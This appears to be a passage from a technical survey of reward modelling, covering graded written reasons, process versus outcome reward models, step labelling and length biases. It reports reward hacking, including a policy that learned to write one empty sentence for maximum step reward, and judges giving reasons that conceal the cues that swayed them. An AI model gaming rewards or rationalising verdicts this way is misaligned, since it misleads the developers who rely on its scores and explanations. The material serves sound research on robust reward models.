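The references are a larger problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references in *R-Align*'s benchmark and also checked the reasons, and it had the lowest failure rate of the models tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5 with thinking and 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may be the best judge, but a model's reasons should also tend to match references it wrote itself. A comparison can have several good reasons, and strict matching penalises a sound reason that the reference leaves out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little because strong models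 mostly agree, though those models may also overlook the same things.

### Turning critiques into reusable criteria

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes RM-NLHF, a method for applying a small set of human critiques to a larger dataset. It trains a checker to predict how good a reason is, then uses the checker's predictions for comparisons that have no human critique. The reward model gets no credit for its reasons if its verdict is wrong.

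A single number does not tell the reward model what it missed. EnGRICH, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains a model to write a list of criteria for each comparison, starting from human critiques. For a new comparison, this model writes the points that a good critique should cover. A verifier then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the quality of the critique is

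$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

If a critique covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong, $q$ is 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Getting a point wrong lowers $q$ more than leaving it out, a distinction missing from the Qwen team's formula.

A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns $1 + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the critique counts, so every right verdict earns more than any wrong one. In the Qwen team's version, a right verdict with no matching reason earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. EnGRICH also learns from comparisons where every sampled verdict is wrong. It gives the reward model the criteria and the marks for one of its failed critiques, but not the right verdict, and has it generate a new attempt. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one in the training data.

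Li and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen team's graded reasons | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

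The Qwen team's method did no better than verdict-only training, but roughly matching it is a reasonable result because the method could use only the fifth of the data that had human critiques. EnGRICH clearly beat both, though its lead over verdict-only training on RM-Bench was just 1.3 and 2.1 points.

Li and colleagues tested EnGRICH with parts removed. When they restricted grading and guided retries to the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, the Gemma model averaged 67.4, the same as with verdict-only training. When they graded all 60,000 comparisons but stopped updating the criteria writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the average was 66.7. The gain therefore depended on both extending the criteria to comparisons without critiques and continuing to train the criteria writer.

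That continued training carries a risk because, on comparisons without a human critique, the criteria writer earns reward when its criteria give higher scores to critiques whose verdicts match the preference label than to those whose verdicts don't. If raters favoured long answers, a criterion such as "notes that answer B is more thorough" would separate the two groups well, and the criteria could bring the shortcut back as an accepted reason for preferring an answer.

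EnGRICH's advantage carried over to a trained policy. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning against EnGRICH's Gemma reward model, a 4B policy rose from 84.8% to 87.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The policy trained against the verdict-only Gemma model fell to 83.7%. EnGRICH's policy also led by about two points on each of two tests of open-ended writing and conversation.

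### Does the stated reason cause the verdict?

All of these checkers compare one text with another, so they can establish that a reward model gave a good reason, but not that the reason led to the verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that receives only text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. The same applies to a checker that grades a reward model.

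Experiments show that language models used as judges often give reasons that don't reflect what influenced their choices. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added labels to answers saying who had written them or whether they were new or old. Both judges it tested chose answers labelled "New" more often, but their reasons rarely mentioned the label and usually cited the quality of the content. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested six kinds of irrelevant cue, including the author's age, gender and ethnicity. Written reasons from closed models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned using the cues less often than those from open models, but the closed models were no less biased. The same mismatch occurs in other tasks. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly changed their answers.

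Training on human reasons could even widen the gap, because raters who lean towards long answers are unlikely to give length as their reason. The reward model is then trained to match verdicts that depend on length and explanations that don't mention it. It can do both by choosing on length and then listing plausible faults in the rejected answer. The Qwen team's failed experiment with reasons alone shows that a model can produce well-graded reasons and a verdict that does not follow from them. Multiplying the two rewards makes the reasons and verdict agree, but the model can achieve this by fitting its reasons to a verdict it has already chosen.

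One remedy is to give the checker information besides the text. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) studied models that were told not to use certain information in the prompt. It gave the reward model an estimate of which parts of the prompt had influenced the answer, so that the reward model could compare the estimate with the explanation. In two controlled settings, models trained this way wrote fewer misleading explanations. A checker that grades a reward model's reasons could use the same kind of estimate, but producing one for every comparison would add to the computation needed for training.

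A developer can also test the finished reward model with edited answers. If the model rejects an advertisement because the text exceeds 100 characters, shortening the text to 95 characters without changing anything else of substance should make the model less sure of its verdict. Its confidence should fall more than it does after an equally large edit that leaves the text over the limit. To test whether the model relies on length without saying so, the developer can pad the losing answer with harmless filler. If padding reverses 20% of the verdicts but only 2% of the new reasons mention length or detail, the model is still relying on length, even if a checker grades its reasons highly.

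## Labelling the steps of a solution

In maths and code, the easiest label to collect is whether the final answer is right. A reward model trained on that label learns to give high scores to any solution with the right final answer, including those that reached it by wrong reasoning or luck. Step labels mark where the working goes wrong, so they should help the reward model tell sound reasoning from a lucky result. They do this fairly well for maths, but the resulting models have other weaknesses that a policy can exploit within a hundred training steps.

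### Two errors that cancel out

Suppose Ana buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $1 each, and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get? A language model answers in four steps:

| Step | Label from the final answer | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = 12 dollars | Right | Right |
| The pens cost 2 × 1 = 2 dollars | Right | Right |
| Together they cost 12 + 2 = 16 dollars | Right | Wrong |
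| The change is 20 − 16 = 6 dollars | Right | None, because labelling stops at the first error |

The total should be $14, and 20 − 16 is 4, not 6, but the two errors cancel, so the final answer of $6 is right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the usual names for the two kinds of model. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is right. In plainer terms, these are answer-trained and step-trained models.

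A step-trained model reads the problem and the steps so far, then outputs a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is right. With $z_t = 1$ for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss for a solution with $T$ labelled steps is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z_t\log p_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

If the model gives each of Ana's first three steps a 0.9 probability of being correct, the loss is 0.11 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.51, and 92% of it comes from the faulty addition. If that step were labelled from the final answer instead, it would add only 0.11, and training would make the model even more confident that 12 + 2 = 16 is correct.

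To choose between whole solutions, the developer has to turn the step scores into one number. The usual options are the product, the minimum and the score of the last step:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's, with two cancelling errors | 0.98, 0.97, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Right, in 4 steps | 0.95 each | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right, in 12 steps | 0.95 each | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
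| Wrong, with one doubtful step | 0.99, 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the step scores favours solutions with few steps, so it ranks the wrong solution in the last row above the correct 12-step solution. The rule for combining scores can therefore introduce a length shortcut that the reward model does not have. Using the last step's score alone makes sense only if each score estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. Otherwise, it ignores every earlier error, as in Ana's case.

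### The founding experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used primary-school word problems and a language model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The model trained on final-answer labels learned from 96 sampled solutions for each of about 7,100 problems, or some 680,000 in all, which a program could label without annotators.

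They then had each reward model help choose among 96 solutions to every test problem:

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two reward models were about equally good. The gap in the last column is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators, since the answer-trained figure is 0.6% if both annotators had to see an error and 8.3% if only one did. The step-trained model started as a copy of the answer-trained one, so its result depends on more than the 1,560 solutions.

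More surprisingly, the answer-trained model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer itself and compare it with the solution's. If so, the shortcut was helpful, because the model learned to check the steps as the easiest way to predict whether the answer was correct.

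Using an answer-trained reward model also reduced reasoning errors in the policies. When a policy was trained directly on whether its final answers were right, 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step. For a policy trained on the solutions that an answer-trained reward model scored highest, the figure was 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because wrong steps in school maths seldom lead to right answers. In a task where bad reasoning often leads to right answers, training a reward model on answers would not teach it to check the reasoning in the same way.

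Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with GPT-4, harder competition problems and far more labels. Their public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress). For most of the project, the researchers showed labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

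Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the step-trained model chose one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The answer-trained model did only slightly better than a majority vote. Combining the step scores by taking their minimum instead of their product made little difference (77.6% against 78.2%). On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the step-trained model got 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

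The two training sets differed in size and in how the solutions were chosen, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner test with smaller models. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers and trained three kinds of small reward model on identical solutions:

- One learned from a check of the final answer.
- One learned whether the large model accepted every step, as a single label for the whole solution.
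- One learned the large model's label for each step.

The single label from the large model worked noticeably better than the check of the final answer. Both give one label per solution, so the improvement probably comes from the large model rejecting solutions like Ana's. Labels for each step worked better still, at every data size, which suggests that marking where the error occurs also helps.

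The test counted only correct final answers, though, so it didn't measure how often the chosen solutions had faulty reasoning. The results on the easiest problems come closer to a test of shortcuts. As the number of solutions to choose from grew, accuracy fell slightly with the answer-trained model but not with the step-trained one. In other words, best-of-n slightly over-optimised against the answer-trained model.

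### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, labels the steps of a solution without human annotators. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the method, a step counts as reliable if its continuations often reach the right answer. The label can be the share of continuations that succeed, or "right" if at least one does. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per problem and 8 continuations per step in its version, which comes to 1,200 continuations per problem if each solution has ten steps.

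Such a label measures a particular model's chance of reaching the right answer from this point, not whether the step is correct. A strong model continuing from "12 + 2 = 16" may correct the error, so the wrong step gets a good label. A correct step in a hard problem may get a bad label because a weak model fails to finish the solution.

If continuations from a step succeed 10% of the time, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The "at least one" rule therefore mislabels a correct step of this kind 43% of the time and an incorrect one 57% of the time. With 32 continuations, it mislabels the incorrect step 97% of the time, so more sampling makes that error worse.

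A formal definition has the same problem. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) assumes that any wrong step leads to a wrong answer, so it treats a step as right if at least one correct solution contains it. Ana's solution includes a faulty addition but reaches the right answer, so the addition counts as right under this definition.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the Qwen team found that reward models trained on sampled labels were worse at locating errors than models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. They got better results by keeping only the data on which the sampled labels and a language model agreed. They also found that many models trained on step labels gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer. Those models had partly gone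 back to judging the answer, which step labels are meant to prevent.

ProcessBench, an earlier test set from the same team, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none, using human experts' judgements as the reference. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), results on ProcessBench showed that reward models trained on step labels usually fail on problems harder than those in the common training sets, and that suitably prompted ordinary language models do better.

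### Which shortcuts remain

The evidence on length is contradictory. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened steps by repeating them or by having a language model reword them at greater length, with the meaning unchanged. The longer versions consistently scored higher. But Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made similar edits and found almost no effect on two well-known open models. These are the average changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

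| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Part of the conflict may come from what each study measured. Zheng and colleagues compared the scores of single steps, while Tiwari and colleagues compared the scores of whole solutions, using the lowest step score for the Qwen model and the last step score for the Skywork model. If padding raises the score of a step that wasn't the lowest, the lowest score doesn't change. The studies also used different reward models.

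The bottom four rows are more worrying, because the score should fall sharply when a solution no longer fits its question. For the swapped question, the paper's text reports that Skywork reliably detects the swap and Qwen mostly doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Some small changes in score are defensible, because an unfounded assumption that plays no part in the later steps does little harm, and a solution that restates its question can be checked without the original. Even so, Tiwari and colleagues reasonably argue that these models are better at ignoring style than at detecting broken logic.

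To reduce the reward model's preference for long steps, Zheng and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how much of the score comes from length, much as ODIN does for whole answers, and added a direct length penalty. When the reward model chose among 16 solutions from a 70B Llama model, average accuracy on two maths tests rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258 in the paper's units. With the penalty alone, accuracy was 58.2%. With two weaker policies, the full method raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

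The bias can also reverse. *LUCID* (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge steps and found that it underrated long steps and late ones. It did worst on restatements in the last fifth of a solution, accepting them 43.9 percentage points less often than it should have. GPT-5-mini was a prompted language model, not a trained reward model, but a reward model trained on its step labels could inherit the bias.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point to a different problem, which is that step-trained models accept too much. On PRMBench, a test set of right and wrong steps, they report:

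| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are right even though only 14% of the solutions are, so a model that accepts nearly every step does well. But Qwen-PRM and GenPRM have almost the same average, which suggests that they differ mainly in their threshold for accepting a step. That threshold is easy to change, but the low averages are harder to fix because they mean that the models can't separate right steps from wrong ones very well.

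The remedy needs no new labels. It trains the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of steps that follow the same beginning, one right and one wrong. To get more pairs, it also takes steps from later in the same solution and labels them wrong at the earlier point, since they skip the work in between. The share of wrong steps that passed fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. Late steps tend to look like conclusions, though, so a model could learn to give conclusions low scores instead of checking whether anything is missing.

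None of these studies trains two reward models on the same solutions, one with step labels and one without, and compares how much length or fluency affects each model's scores. That experiment would directly test whether step labels reduce reliance on these shortcuts, and the public data are sufficient to run it.

### Optimising against step scores

Agrawal and colleagues also derive how false acceptances limit best-of-n. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects whole solutions, a share $p$ of the solutions are right, and the model accepts a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. If it never rejects a right one, the chance of ending up with a right solution approaches

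$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as n grows. With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 71%, however many solutions the developer samples. They conclude that false acceptances cap performance while false rejections merely slow the search. This is true of false rejections only when there are no false acceptances. If the model in this example also rejected half of the right solutions, the limit would fall to 56%. The formula also doesn't apply directly to graded scores, where a wrong solution does damage only if it outscores the right ones.

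Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, with a step-trained model's score as the only reward. When the score came from a small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3–4%. When it came from the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

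That sentence contains no error, so a model that looks for errors gives it the highest score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that policies can earn step rewards by writing wordy but empty steps, and rates final-answer checks as the hardest signal to exploit.

For the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from style. They had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems while keeping the maths the same:

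| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| From the original policy | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The same kind of edit had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, at least with the larger Skywork model. So, as with length, a test on existing solutions can miss a style that the policy discovers during training. The other 57% also reflected little, if any, improvement in reasoning, since so few answers were right.

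This was a harsh test. The policy could solve almost none of the problems at first, so it had few good solutions to learn from, and the reward didn't require an answer. Most developers would add a check of the final answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one such method for code, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the reasoning only if the resulting program runs correctly. Under the same rule, the one-sentence solution would have earned no reward, and the step score could still have penalised solutions like Ana's, which reach the right answer with incorrect working.

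### When only the answer earns a reward

If a program can check every answer, a developer might skip step labels and trust that rewarding correct answers will also produce good reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (April 2026) tested this on 40 puzzle-like tasks, mainly with a 3B Qwen model, by measuring two properties of the written reasoning.

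Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that has settled on its answer before it starts to reason scores close to zero.

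Reasoning is sufficient if another reader could get the answer from it alone. To test this, a program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and a second language model predicts the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning passes if the two predictions match, even if both are wrong, so the test is lenient.

Training on final answers reduced the causal importance of the reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning was contributing little to performance. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

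Yu and colleagues then added either measure to the reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could pass the sufficiency test by copying the question into its reasoning, so they repeated the measurement with the copied passages removed, and the gains remained. Training the policy to imitate a stronger model's example solutions before reinforcement learning also raised both measures. On eight tasks where both had been near zero, 64 examples raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65.

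These extra rewards need no step labels and take little compute, but they don't measure whether the steps are true. A clear, complete and influential argument can score well on both even if it contains a mistake.

### What step labels cost

Step labels cost much more than answer labels when a program can check the answer, because the answer labels are then free. When a person has to check the solution instead, the difference is small. Lightman and colleagues point out that the person must look for the first mistake anyway, so recording its location adds little work.

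The cost gap between human and sampled labels is far larger. Before filtering, PRM800K had 1,085,590 labels. At an assumed 20 seconds per label and $25 an hour, they would take about 6,000 hours and cost about $150,000, and people who can check competition maths may well charge more. Sampling eight continuations for each of 800,000 steps produces 6.4 million continuations, which would cost about $640 at an assumed 200 tokens each and $0.50 per million tokens. Even if these assumptions are off by a factor of ten, sampling is much cheaper.

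Sampling continuations is not worthwhile, however, if it mislabels the hard steps, which a reward model most needs to learn. A sensible compromise is to have a strong language model judge every step, check its labels by sampling continuations, and pay people to settle some of the disagreements. They should also label a few hundred random steps, because the two automatic methods may agree on a wrong label.

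### Where steps are hard to define

Even in reasoning tasks, it can be unclear what counts as a step. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports splitting solutions by sentence, line and explicit tags, and scoring the pieces with a language model, rules and a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful training signal on either dataset at any of the three model sizes. A step reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not suit logical inference.

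Open-ended writing is even harder to label step by step. A paragraph of a cover letter is neither right nor wrong, and its value depends on the rest of the letter. Sampled labels don't help, because there is no final answer to check the continuations against. Some long tasks can be divided into parts that people can judge separately. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a system that summarised books by combining summaries of short passages, so that a person could compare each summary with its passage. For a poem or a piece of advice, a developer is better off with attribute ratings or written reasons, which can refer to a particular sentence without requiring someone to judge all the others.
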